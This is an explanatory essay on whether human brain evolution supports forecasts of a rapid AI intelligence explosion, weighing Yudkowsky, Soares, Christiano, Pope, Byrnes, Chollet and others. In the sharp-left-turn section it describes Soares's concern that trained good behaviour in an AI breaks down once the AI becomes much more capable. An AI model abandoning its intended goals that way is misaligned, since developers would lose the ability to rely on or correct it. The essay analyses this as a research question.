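The inference from brain size assumes that hominids were near a balance between the benefits and drawbacks of different organs. If food became more plentiful, hominids could have supported a larger brain without any improvement in its design. Growth would then show only that extra brain tissue had some benefit. The fourfold limit is also hard to interpret, because large heads make childbirth difficult. Yudkowsky doubts that this barrier was decisive, because Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans. He infers that selection for size alone has not been strong in recent evolution, and accepts that the benefits of extra brain tissue may have levelled off.

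A more serious problem for the timing argument is that selection on intelligence probably became stronger as hominids did more with their brains. If it became a thousand times stronger after *Homo erectus*, the 1.8 million years since then could contain as much selection on brains as all of earlier animal history, so the later improvements might have been very hard to evolve.

One of Yudkowsky's two replies is that strong selection cannot rush mutations that depend on each other. If gene B helps only when gene A is present, A has to become common before selection can favour B. This fits the anatomy, since human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains rather than new organs.

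His other reply is a mathematical argument that brain evolution would have almost stopped if each improvement had brought a much smaller advantage than the one before. A mutation that raises its carrier's average number of offspring by a fraction s has a probability of about 2s of spreading through the whole population. If it does spread, this takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations in a population of N. When s is 3 per cent and N is 500,000, the chance is 6 per cent and the time is 875 generations. When s is ten times smaller, the chance drops to 0.6 per cent and the time rises to about 8,750 generations.

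But the formula only limits how small the reproductive advantage could have been. Under stronger selection, a smaller gain in intelligence can produce the same advantage. Yudkowsky accepts this for sexual selection, in which everyone might compete for the mate who seems slightly cleverer than the rest. An AI trying to solve a scientific problem gains no such advantage from being slightly better. But ordinary competition among hominids could have had a similar effect to sexual selection. If they increasingly competed with one another on intelligence, as he thinks they did, smaller and smaller gains could have kept spreading. His conclusion therefore holds only if the reproductive value of intelligence did not rise too much.

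### From steady selection to self-improvement

The argument also assumes that engineers can improve intelligence more easily than natural selection did. Yudkowsky's example is the freely rotating wheel, which natural selection has produced only a handful of times because useful intermediate forms are rare. An engineer can picture the finished wheel and build it. He concedes that the relative difficulty of each step could still differ between engineering and natural selection. Engineers might take eighty years to build an AI as capable as *Homo erectus* and ninety more to reach *Homo sapiens*, even if both steps were easier for them than for natural selection. He would find this astonishing, because humans and chimpanzees share most of their brain architecture. Critics reply that brain evolution is a different kind of process, so its difficulties may be a poor guide to those of engineering.

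To get from steady progress to a fast rise, Yudkowsky replaces the outside pressure of natural selection with the AI's own efforts. A simple model shows what this change can do. Let E be the total design effort so far and let I be the resulting intelligence, with I = E^b. Natural selection supplies effort at a constant rate. If b is 1, intelligence then rises in a straight line over time. A self-improving AI supplies its own effort, and if that effort is proportional to its intelligence, then dE/dt = E^b. The results depend on b:

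| Returns on effort | Under steady outside selection | When the AI supplies the effort |
|---|---|---|
| b = ½, diminishing | Intelligence grows with the square root of time | It grows in a straight line |
| b = 1, constant | It grows in a straight line | It grows exponentially |
| b = 2, increasing | It grows with the square of time | It reaches infinity in finite time |

Yudkowsky reads the hominid record as showing constant or moderately increasing returns. He adds that growing selection pressure could account for the apparent increase, so constant returns are the more cautious reading. In this model, constant returns lead to exponential growth, which falls short of self-sustaining acceleration. Fossils also cannot show whether an AI would double its ability in a day or a decade. Yudkowsky's prediction that a self-improving mind will either stall or take off quickly therefore needs more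 support than the hominid record provides.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, who works on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), uses human evolution to argue that progress may be abrupt. In *A central AI alignment problem* (Soares, 2022), he calls the moment when an AI starts to work well far outside its training the "sharp left turn". Set out in steps, the argument is:

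1. Natural selection shaped the human line by the same gradual process that shaped other animals.
2. Human abilities nevertheless rose far above those of other animals in a short time by evolutionary standards.
3. AI training is also a gradual process, and nobody knows at what point it will produce a similar kind of general ability.
4. AI abilities may therefore rise abruptly too.

Soares points out that humans with machines far outdo other animals in airspeed, altitude and cargo capacity. Humans landed on the Moon without generations of natural selection for rocket engineering, because a more general ability was enough. He expects an AI to master physics or bioengineering in the same way, without specific training for its most impressive feats.

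Soares is mainly concerned about what will happen to the AI's goals. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people invented condoms, and those who came to understand natural selection did not make leaving more descendants their goal. He expects the good behaviour that developers train into an AI to break down in a similar way once the AI becomes much more capable.

He lists several replies without answering them: that natural selection was not a very intelligent optimiser, that humans may not have been so far above the evolutionary trend, and that their advantage may have come from the invention of culture, which AI cannot repeat. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* also argues that the jump in human capabilities had causes specific to evolution.

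*Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, from If Anyone Builds It, presents a later version of the argument based on thresholds. Hominid brains grew larger and better in small steps, yet a very large gap in ability opened up. A small change can have a large effect when it carries a system past a critical point. AI models can also grow much faster than brains did. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2.

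This version of the argument is hard to test because nobody knows what the human threshold was. It may have been language, abstract thought or a combination of several abilities. If it was language, the same jump may not happen in AI, since language models learn from human writing from the start. One case shows that a gradual process can produce an abrupt rise, but not how often it does.

### The problem of selection effects

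All three arguments use evidence from Earth, where intelligence did evolve. Shulman and Bostrom object that only on such a planet could anyone ask how easily intelligence evolves. Whether human-level intelligence appears on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, every civilisation that evolves will find that evolution produced its ancestors. The bare fact that intelligence evolved on Earth therefore may not show that it was easy to evolve.

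Whether the objection succeeds depends on how people should reason from their own existence. Suppose a fair coin determines how many people exist, ten if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers who exist. A person in this world should still think heads and tails equally likely. The self-indication assumption adds that people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, which makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads.

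The self-indication assumption restores the existence proof with little further argument, because many more observers like us will exist if intelligence evolves easily. If easy and hard evolution seemed equally likely beforehand, easy evolution becomes 10^1000 times as likely as hard. Shulman and Bostrom recognise that some people will distrust such a strong conclusion from so little evidence. The assumption also implies that anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us must be certain that there are.

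### Convergent evolution

Observers are bound to find intelligence in their own ancestry, so under the self-sampling assumption the case has to rest on facts they were not bound to find, such as intelligence in other lineages. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses evolved large brains, memory and tool use independently. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without any training, a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to reach food. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, also use tools.

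If complex learning evolved several times from such simple beginnings, the steps leading to it were probably not extremely hard. Shulman and Bostrom caution that octopus or crow brains may work in ways that could never scale up to human ability, just as a chess program can't easily become a general thinker. They add that all these animals inherited neurons, which evolved only once and might have required extraordinary luck, and that no other living species has reached the human level. This last fact is weaker evidence of difficulty than it seems, because the first species to get there might take over the niche or drive its rivals to extinction.

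### The timing of evolutionary steps

The physicist Brandon Carter and Hanson developed a way to estimate how many very unlikely steps lie in our past. In one analogy, someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error. Some of the locks would normally take much longer than an hour, and we hear only about the rare people who open all five. For those people, a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that takes a million years both open in about the same time, a fraction of an hour. The time left after the last lock also tends to be about as long as each hard lock took.

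The Earth will probably remain habitable for about another billion years. If intelligence had required many hard steps, the last of them would probably have come much closer to the end of that period. Hanson calculates that even with seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as Earth did. Hard steps also tend to be spread out over a planet's history, so Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one probably occurred in the six million years since the human and chimpanzee lines split.

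Yudkowsky goes further and argues that the time from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* was too short to contain a hard step. This does not follow if the wait for that step began much earlier. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, counts the appearance of humans as an unlikely step, because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. If he is right, the fact that the step happened in our recent ancestry is no evidence that it was easy. A single unlikely event could also have started the brain growth that followed, even though steady growth over millions of years doesn't itself look like a stroke of luck.

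Watson's version of the model allows for long delays while life changed the atmosphere and climate, and its best fit is two or three hard steps, including the appearance of humans. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been none. In their model, complex life could not evolve until the environment could support it, and innovations can look unique because competitors died out or had no opportunity to evolve. All eight earlier lists they compared include *Homo sapiens* as a hard step. But the team finds precursors of human tool use, communication and social learning in other animals, which weakens the case for that choice. They present their model as a testable alternative and do not claim to have refuted the older one.

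Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the self-indication assumption strongly supports the existence proof and the self-sampling assumption perhaps supports it moderately. Chalmers accepts that their objection has force. He is fairly sympathetic to the self-indication assumption and agrees that octopuses are useful evidence, but he now treats the evolutionary argument as secondary. His main argument for the possibility of AI is that people could simulate a human brain in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

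### What each argument would establish

If the existence proof is sound, people can build AI of roughly human ability, and will do so within centuries unless something stops them. The proof does not show that such an AI could improve itself, or that its improvements would compound. Chalmers uses it only to support the claim that there will be AI. He relies on the proportionality thesis for the later step to superintelligence, and the existence proof does not support that thesis.

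If the argument from returns is sound, improving a mind does not become steeply harder between the ape level and the human level. An intelligence explosion, in which improvements compound, would also require the difficulty to stay manageable above the human level, where there is no evolutionary record. Yudkowsky argues that there is no known reason for the difficulty to rise sharply at that point. He also thinks human brains have obvious room for improvement, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

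If the argument for a sharp left turn is sound, AI abilities may jump after a long period of gradual progress. Soares says he is not talking about recursive self-improvement, because humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own minds. Such a jump would therefore not show that self-improvement compounds. But it could lead to compounding self-improvement if the new abilities included AI research, since a system that had been little help in designing its successor might quickly become very good at it.

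## The argument that brain evolution is a different kind of process

Critics of the arguments from evolution accept that natural selection produced human intelligence, but they doubt that the history of brains shows how fast a machine could improve itself, because natural selection and engineering work differently. Several also attribute humans' rapid rise to a feature of evolution that AI development lacks. If they are right, that rise gives forecasters no reason to expect AI progress to follow the same pattern.

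### Five points of comparison

Natural selection and engineering both produce variants, test them and keep some. They differ in how they do this, what they select for and whether the improver itself gets better.

| | Natural selection on brains | Engineered self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| What proposes changes | Mutation and the mixing of parents' genes, with no regard for usefulness | People or AI systems with some idea of what a change will do |
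| What tests them | Whole lives in the real world | Reasoning, benchmarks and experiments, mostly on computers |
| What the process rewards | Leaving more offspring | Whatever the developers measure |
| What carries over to the next round | Genes, plus whatever culture can transmit | Code, weights, data and test results, which developers can copy |
| Whether the improver changes | Very little | It can, if the new system helps to design the next |

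The philosophers Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that foresight is the most important difference between evolution and AI development. They were responding to a claim that natural selection will make AI systems selfish, but their comparison is also useful here. In their view, a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the standard Darwinian case, changes are small and random, and offspring inherit only from their parents. AI development is far from this case because engineers can replace a whole design at once and borrow ideas from rival systems. They add that this holds whether people or self-improving AI systems make the changes.

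Both columns of the table simplify. Bacteria often pick up genes from unrelated bacteria, so biological inheritance does not always run from parent to offspring. Training sets a language model's weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the model's errors. This is more directed than mutation, but developers don't plan the resulting weights. Some AI systems also use evolutionary search. Foresight therefore describes the choice of architecture, data and training method better than it describes the training run itself.

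### No brain designed its successor

Hominids with better brains made better tools and outwitted rivals, but they did not redesign their brains. However intelligent they became, their brains still evolved through mutation and selection. Growing intelligence may have changed the competition so that selection favoured intelligence more strongly, but it did not make mutations more likely to be useful. The AI researcher Pope (2023) points out in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* that people still cannot change the architecture of their own brains. Human history therefore contains no feedback loop like the one that would arise if AI systems did AI research.

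Yudkowsky agrees, and concludes that AI should improve faster than brains did. His 2002 chapter classed the evolution of hominids, like human culture, as weak self-improvement. In a mailing-list reply of July 2006, he stood by this and gave examples of what people cannot do, such as run their neurons at 200 million cycles a second instead of 200, do arithmetic without noise, or add a hundred times as much brain. These are all hardware changes. He suspected that changes to the brain's built-in algorithms would matter even more, but found them harder to illustrate.

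Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) returned to the question in a written exchange. Yudkowsky said that people have no experience of recursive self-improvement, because they have no documentation of their own source code and cannot copy themselves to test changes.

The lack of a feedback loop in brain evolution does not by itself mean that AI will improve faster. Removing one limit on a process speeds it up if the rest of the process still works as well as before. Selection tested each change to the hominid brain in whole animals over their entire lives, across large populations and hundreds of thousands of generations. An AI working on its successor would have feedback and foresight, but its tests would be far fewer and narrower. Whether it would improve faster depends on how much testing foresight can replace. Brain evolution can't show how much, because it involved no foresight.

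The computer scientist Eric Baum, author of *What Is Thought?*, questioned whether weak and strong self-improvement really differ. In the email that Yudkowsky was answering, he suggested that the top level of an intelligent system may have to be very simple. His example was an auctioneer that compares bids from many modules and picks the highest, without using any information about how the modules arrived at them. The auctioneer never has to improve, because better modules can make the system more intelligent. Baum saw something similar in evolution, where lineages have become better at evolving, for example by acquiring useful chunks of design that can combine in new ways.

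Yudkowsky replied that an AI's whole intelligence can work on improving the AI, so it matters little which level the gains occur at. This is a good answer for AI, because better modules can make later improvements easier to find, just as a better auctioneer can.

But Baum's remark about evolution is a problem for Yudkowsky's own argument from returns, which assumes that natural selection's method of search did not improve. If the human line had become more evolvable, progress could have stayed steady even as improvements got harder to find.

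### Selection did not reward general intelligence

For most animals, a talent for science or engineering would do little to increase the number of offspring. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggests that this may explain why human abilities rose so abruptly. He observes that a chimpanzee's success depends mainly on things other than making technology, doing science or building up culture. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at all three might therefore not have spread. Once circumstances changed and these skills began to help animals reproduce, selection could have produced the easy improvements in quick succession.

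Natural selection also can't favor a skill because it will matter to distant descendants. It acts mostly on individuals, who may gain very little from passing on knowledge to the next generation because much of the benefit of culture goes to the group. AI developers, by contrast, want their systems to be useful and will constantly look for easy gains, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly. He accepts that a single training run can switch abruptly from neglecting a skill to improving it, but he doesn't expect this of the field as a whole.

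Christiano also argues that this explanation limits what anyone can learn from the human jump. Suppose intelligence is an ordinary technology, and that before looking at the fossils we would have given a one-in-three chance that selection would not favor the relevant skills at first but would later. An abrupt jump would then have had at least about a one-in-three chance of happening anyway, so seeing one can multiply the odds that intelligence is unlike other technologies by at most about three. If the chance were one in a hundred, the limit would be a factor of a hundred. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how plausible Christiano's explanation was before we saw the fossils, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

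In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky objected that this argument does not change the most important fact, which is that a brain selection had tested on tasks such as chipping flint turned out to be general enough to build a nuclear plant. He reasoned that because natural selection adds genes slowly, there cannot be very many changes separating this brain from a chimpanzee's. Some small changes to a mind must therefore make it far more general, and AI researchers might come across one. He accepted that progress should look at least somewhat different when developers are aiming for generality.

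Both accounts allow for small changes with large effects. They differ on whether developers will adopt these changes one at a time, as each becomes available, or miss some for years and then gain a great deal at once.

Developers could well miss some. Ngo (2020), in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, suspects that people who had never seen cultural learning would not have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers made a large mistake of this kind when they dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book on the limits of simple ones.

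Ngo adds that developers cannot always reward the ability they want. GPT-3's developers trained it to predict text and hoped it would also gain broader skills. In such cases, general ability is a by-product, as it was in hominids. This weakens the contrast between what selection rewards and what developers reward, at least for abilities that are hard to measure.

Ngo gave rough probabilities for the two claims that Christiano's argument combines. He gave 50 per cent to the claim that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and 30 per cent to the claim that developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their AIs. If the claims were independent, the probability that both are true would be about 15 per cent. AI progress could still be smoother than human evolution if developers overlooked only a few such changes,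 so Ngo considers the argument plausible but far from convincing.

### When learning survived death

Another group of critics attributes most of the human rise to culture. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich holds that people dominate other species because of the tools and institutions that cumulative culture has produced, not because individuals are clever. Clarke and Heyes (2016) are sympathetic to this general view in *The swashbuckling anthropologist*, their review of his book. Berglund (2020) applies it to forecasting in *Refining the Evolutionary Analogy to AI*. On this account, people got from the savanna to civilisation because the mechanism of improvement changed from genetic to cultural evolution. Forecasters who expect a similar leap from AI would need to identify a similar change of mechanism. Berglund considers recursive self-improvement one candidate and fast coordination among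 AI systems another.

Pope works out how large the change was. In most species, as he describes them, everything that a generation has learned disappears when it dies, and only a slight shift in the species' genes remains. In humans, culture carries part of the learning forward. His estimate of the difference this makes runs as follows:

1. A generation lasts 20 years, or about 630 million seconds.
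2. A brain makes two updates a second, so it makes about 1.2 billion in that time.
3. One part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the culture for good, which is the equivalent of about 120,000 updates.
4. Natural selection makes one update per generation, so culture moves roughly 100,000 times faster than genes.

The length of a generation is the only input that is close to measured. The rate of two updates a second, which Pope considers conservative, and the fraction that culture preserves are both guesses. The comparison also assumes that one update to a brain stores at least as much useful information as a generation of selection. Pope thinks it probably stores more. Yudkowsky's estimate that selection can add only about one bit to the genome per generation makes the assumption more plausible, though his figure is also rough.

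Even large errors would not reverse the result, because culture would still keep pace with genes if only one part in 1.2 billion survived. Deciding what to count as progress is harder. Children mostly learn what their elders already knew, which preserves knowledge without adding to it. Culture advances only through new knowledge, and nobody knows how much of that early human groups produced.

Pope concludes that the human jump had a cause that AI development does not share. Brains had always done enormous amounts of learning, but nearly all of it was wasted until culture emerged. To recreate those conditions, a developer would have to run billions of learning steps for every step of an outer search, then delete each learner. Developers instead put most of their computing power into one large training run.

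Pope also cites a method for training models to learn quickly that used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop. Other researchers later got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner loop.

New models do start from scratch, so developers throw away the computation that went into old ones. Pope replies that this waste is small because each leading model uses many times more computation than the one before. If the factor were ten, all earlier training runs together would have used only about 11 per cent as much computation as the latest. Reusing that computation perfectly would hardly change the rate of progress.

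### How much of the rise culture explains

Pope's description of other animals is too simple. The young of many species imitate their parents, so some of what an animal learns outlasts it. Yet none of those species rose the way humans did, so passing on knowledge can't fully explain the human rise. Something else must have made it much more valuable to humans.

Copying accuracy may be part of the answer. If learners copy a skill correctly 90 per cent of the time, the first failure comes after about ten copies on average, and at 95 per cent it comes after about twenty. Ngo uses this effect to argue that modest gains in other mental skills could quite suddenly make culture much more useful. AI systems might change in a similar way, with one skill becoming valuable only once several others are good enough.

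In his reply to Baum, Yudkowsky accepted that much of the human mind's software may be cultural, but argued that it needs the right kind of brain to run on. For example, telling a person to try to disprove their own theories may teach them something important about how to think, but carving the same advice on a rock has no effect on the rock. A bonobo named Kanzi learned some parts of human communication, but nobody expected him to be capable of a college education. These examples show that culture alone was not enough, but they don't show how much the brain had to change before culture could develop rapidly.

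Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety and neuroscience, thinks Pope has explained only a third of the process. In *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, Byrnes (2025) argues that open-ended progress requires people to produce and share ideas, select the good ones, and keep building on them. Pope's argument is about sharing. Language models already absorb human knowledge on a huge scale, so they can take part in sharing without causing a sudden rise in capability. Byrnes expects a much bigger effect when AI systems can also judge whether new ideas make sense, permanently discard the bad ones, and build on the rest without human help.

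In January 2025 Byrnes judged that publicly available models could not do this to any significant degree. A model might notice a mistake within a conversation, but the correction did not become part of its permanent knowledge the way it does when a scientist changes a belief or a new textbook drops an old error. AI systems have since proved long-standing conjectures in mathematics, but software can check proofs, and Byrnes was mainly concerned with fields that have no such check.

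If Byrnes was right about the models of the time, they resembled Pope's animals in that much of what they worked out in use was lost afterwards. In the comments on Pope's essay, readers have discussed a related case, in which a reasoning model writes a long chain of thought before training updates its weights. This looks a little like a lifetime of learning followed by one step of selection. One reader replied that training can draw on the contents of the chain, whereas genes cannot record what an animal saw or thought. The model also keeps its weights from one chain to the next, so it does not start again from nothing.

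Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome with the program that trains an AI, a person's lifetime of learning with the training run, and an adult with the trained model. To replace evolution in the analogy, he imagines a designer named Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago, left them alone and has now come back.

Human brains have changed little in that time, but Ev would find many things she had not anticipated, from video games to hormonal birth control. Byrnes expects that she would be even more surprised after another 100,000 years. This is a reasonable objection to treating the human rise as a one-time gain from learning that had previously been wasted, since people kept accumulating knowledge long after culture began. That accumulation is still weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense, because Ev's design for the brain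 stays the same throughout. The story therefore supports the claim that a learner of fixed design can gain a great deal of ability, but it is not evidence about a learner that redesigns itself.

### Pope's concession

Under the heading "Fast takeoff is still possible", Pope describes two ways that AI could advance rapidly. AI systems could contribute to AI research, and progress could accelerate sharply around the time that they contribute more than people do. They could also seek out new training data for themselves, for example by running rapid cycles of biological experiments and learning from the results.

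He expects both to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture, because neither would suddenly introduce a form of learning several orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also points out that researchers can already experiment with early versions of both, so they don't have to rely on human prehistory to predict what will happen.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this concedes almost everything. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), he compares AI systems that work on AI research to people who work out how to teach others, and AI systems that gather their own training data to parents who prepare lessons for their children. Pope attributes humanity's rise to these kinds of teaching. If an AI could do research as well as a person, but at machine speed and in many copies, Mowshowitz sees no reason why progress would not speed up by orders of magnitude.

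He also places a fast rise in AI in a longer series of stages, in which cultural transmission lasted tens of thousands of years, farming societies thousands, industrial ones hundreds, and the information age decades. A stage lasting years and then one lasting months would fit. The pattern is weak evidence, since whoever draws up the list can choose where each stage begins. His point about copies and speed is stronger because it does not depend on the analogy with culture or on anything about human evolution. The likely size of the speed-up depends on practical matters, such as whether all those AI researchers would have enough computing power for their experiments.

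Pope and Mowshowitz also disagree about whether evolution is evidence at all. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human jump, and AI development lacks it, we should stop using evolution to forecast AI. He imagines a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers can learn nothing from the explosions except to avoid landmines. Mowshowitz replies that if human abilities had grown slowly and evenly over millions of years, people would have taken that as a reason to expect gradual progress in AI. He concludes that the abrupt rise must count at least a little against that expectation.

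Mowshowitz is right about someone who knows only that the human rise happened, but an explanation can remove most of the value of evidence. A fever is a reason to suspect many illnesses, but once a test identifies the infection causing it, the fever is very little evidence for the others. Pope's conclusion would follow if culture fully explained the human rise. As long as the contributions of culture, brain changes and shifting rewards remain uncertain, the rise is still some evidence, though much weaker than it would be without any of these explanations.

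### Whether thought can replace trial and error

Natural selection produced human intelligence by trying out vast numbers of animals in the real world. Baum thought that finding good mental software was an NP-hard problem. No known method solves every case of such a problem without an amount of computation that can grow exponentially with the problem's size. Baum believed that evolution had done part of this computation, and that millions or billions of human brains had done more by improving ideas and passing them on through language. If so, a machine could not get far by thinking about its own design unless it could match that computation.

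Yudkowsky answered that hominid history does not look like the solution of an NP-hard problem. In a typical problem of that kind, failed attempts give little information about where a rare solution lies, and repairing one part tends to break another, so small improvements don't add up. If finding any workable intelligence had been this hard, he argued, animals would have had none until selection found the human brain by luck, and even a search through 10^44 possibilities would have been far too small. Instead, each species built on the partial intelligence of its ancestors.

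Yudkowsky accepted that perfect intelligence is NP-hard, and he credited Justin Corwin with suggesting that evolution may have explored only the lowest part of the range of intelligence, where large gains are easy to find. Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion in practice, because an AI that searched well enough to reach the hard part would already be far above human intelligence.

His answer deals with Baum's technical claim, but a search can require an enormous number of trials without being NP-hard. An evolutionary process that needed anything like 10^44 trials gives little reason to expect that an AI could improve itself without them. Nobody knows how far above the human level further improvement becomes hard, so the size of the leap Yudkowsky expects is a guess.

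The blogger Alexander Kruel made a broader case for the importance of luck in *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* (2011). He grants that intelligence has advantages over evolution, since it can pursue a goal, think ahead, skip designs that would not work, run experiments directly and borrow solutions from others. But he argues that these advantages help mainly with problems whose outlines people already know. In his view, a dramatic improvement to intelligence would require real novelty, and both intelligence and evolution depend on "dumb luck" for that.

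Kruel gives the example of flight, saying that aircraft have never matched the energy efficiency and manoeuvrability of birds and insects, despite all the advantages of engineering. But the comparison depends heavily on the choice of measure, because aircraft far outdo birds in speed, altitude and cargo. The example better supports the view that engineers soon surpass evolution on the things they set out to improve but can remain behind on the rest. That would be enough for recursive self-improvement if AI research were one of those things.

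Kruel also argues that most abilities depend on slow feedback from the environment, so a simulated human mind with an internet connection would still need a lot of practice with real people to become good at charming them. In the same essay, he asked why no algorithm had yet taught itself chess from the rules alone. AlphaZero later did so by playing against itself. It needed no human opponents because a chess simulator can supply any number of games and judge every result perfectly. Trial and error was still essential, but it went much faster because it took place inside a computer.

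Byrnes thinks judgement can replace some of the trials as well. Mathematicians who spent a month in a locked building with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, even with no new data and no software to check their proofs. They have a trained sense of which ideas are plausible and fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment. He compares experiments to the fuel of research and discernment to its engine and steering wheel. Some scientists make far more lasting progress than others from the same amount of measurement, because they are better at deciding what to measure and what the results mean.

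A sceptic could reply that fields without clear tests, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made little progress for decades. Byrnes sees some truth in this but thinks it is much too strong. Still, the objection suggests that discernment works best when combined with regular checks against reality.

Such checks are easier in AI research than in most sciences. Many experiments run entirely on computers and produce a score, and small ones can sometimes stand in for large ones. Pope notes that OpenAI predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models that used 1,000 to 10,000 times less computation, though a small model may not reveal an ability that appears only in a large one. Natural selection had no equivalent, because it could act on a mutation only in actual hominids, not in small-scale versions of them.

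### Forecasts that do not depend on human history

Brain evolution differs from engineering, so the timing and shape of human history are not a sound basis for forecasting AI progress. Someone who expects AI to leap ahead because hominids did must show that a similar cause is at work in AI, such as learning that goes to waste or a valuable skill that developers have failed to reward. Brains took millions of years to improve, but no brain could ever work on its own design, so their slow pace is not evidence that AI will improve slowly.

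This objection has little effect on the existence proof, which requires only that natural selection produced intelligence by some ordinary physical process. It weakens the argument from returns more. That argument infers how hard it is for engineers to improve minds from how hard it was for selection, but engineers and selection find and test changes differently.

Whether engineered improvements compound depends on how much each new AI system speeds up the design of its successor, compared with how much harder the successor is to design. Researchers have to look for evidence of this speedup in AI development rather than in hominid evolution, because a cleverer hominid did not speed up the design of the next brain.

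## The case that self-improvement runs into diminishing returns

Sceptics of an intelligence explosion give several reasons to expect the gains from self-improvement to shrink. Each improvement may be harder to find than the one before, or something other than intelligence may hold progress back. Some also argue that logic or information theory limits what a system can gain by working on itself.

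### Many small innovations

In his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson argued that a single project is unlikely to pull far ahead of the world by improving its own tools, because a new technology needs thousands of small insights as well as a few key ones. The small ones come from a large community of people who build and use the technology. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart wanted his group to use its tools to build better tools, then repeat the process. The tools were years ahead of their time, but the group never outgrew the rest of the computer industry. Other companies took up its ideas and made them practical.

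Hanson expected the same of AI. He thought a capable mind would depend more on a large stock of knowledge and skills than on one clever design, so a system that rewrote itself would make many modest gains. Other teams would make such gains too, and those that traded with each other would share them, while a project that kept to itself would have to do everything alone.

This argument is about who gains, and it leaves open whether the gains compound. AI systems could speed up progress across a whole economy without any one of them taking the lead. Hanson himself thought machine intelligence might one day make the world economy double in weeks or months. He seems to have underestimated how far a few general ideas could go, since much of the ability of today's language models comes from training one architecture at ever larger scale. But several companies have built models of similar ability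 from those ideas, which fits his expectation that innovations spread.

### Intelligence and its surroundings

François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, went further in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Yudkowsky quoted and answered it point by point in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded.

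Chollet argued that intelligence always fits a particular body and environment. A human brain in an octopus's body, for example, might not survive more than a few days. He also held that most human problem-solving ability lies outside the brain, in books, computers and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago could not have used abilities that depend on writing or mathematics. People with very high IQs today do not achieve proportionally more than others. He concluded that a superhuman AI could not build a better one by itself, because building a superhuman AI takes a whole civilisation.

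Chollet also argued that self-improving systems are common and do not explode. His main example is science, because its discoveries help scientists make further discoveries. Scientific effort has grown exponentially, yet he judged that physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he called recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing", but said that when one part of a system improves, another part becomes the bottleneck.

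Yudkowsky's best reply is that the most gifted people have brains of about the same size, speed and design as everyone else's. Their achievements are therefore a poor guide to what a mind a hundred times larger or a million times faster could do, just as the cleverest chimpanzee is a poor guide to what humans can do. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself Go and surpassed everything people had learned about the game in three days. An AI may need experience of its environment, but not necessarily decades of it. Like chess, though, Go is a favourable case, because a computer can simulate it perfectly.

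Yudkowsky argued that a group does not always outdo an individual, citing a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who chose their moves together online. Human brains combine inefficiently because they can communicate only through slow channels such as speech. The example supports his case less than it seems to, because a team can divide research into separate projects much more easily than it can divide a chess game.

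Chollet had also claimed that no complex real-world system grows exponentially. Yudkowsky answered that the world economy does. He broadly agreed that recent science has advanced at a steady rate, but blamed this on human bureaucracy, a problem he did not expect a single unified AI to have. Economic growth refutes Chollet's general claim, but doesn't show that growth can continue without ever more effort, and economists have found that sustaining it has taken much more effort over time.

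### Research that takes more and more effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) measures how much research it takes to keep a technology improving at a constant percentage rate. It defines research productivity as the yearly growth rate divided by the effective number of researchers. It estimates that number by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers.

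Their clearest case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of around 35 per cent a year, a rate that stayed roughly constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold, so by 2014 each researcher contributed only about one eighteenth as much to the growth rate as in 1971. When the team counted the industry's spending in other ways, the fall ranged from a factor of 8 to 26.

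They found declines almost everywhere they looked:

| What research was improving | Yearly fall in research productivity |
|---|---|
| Density of computer chips | 6.8 per cent |
| Crop yields | About 5 per cent |
| Survival from cancer and heart disease | About 5 per cent |
| Output of individual firms, on average | About 10 per cent |
| Efficiency of the whole US economy | 5.1 per cent |

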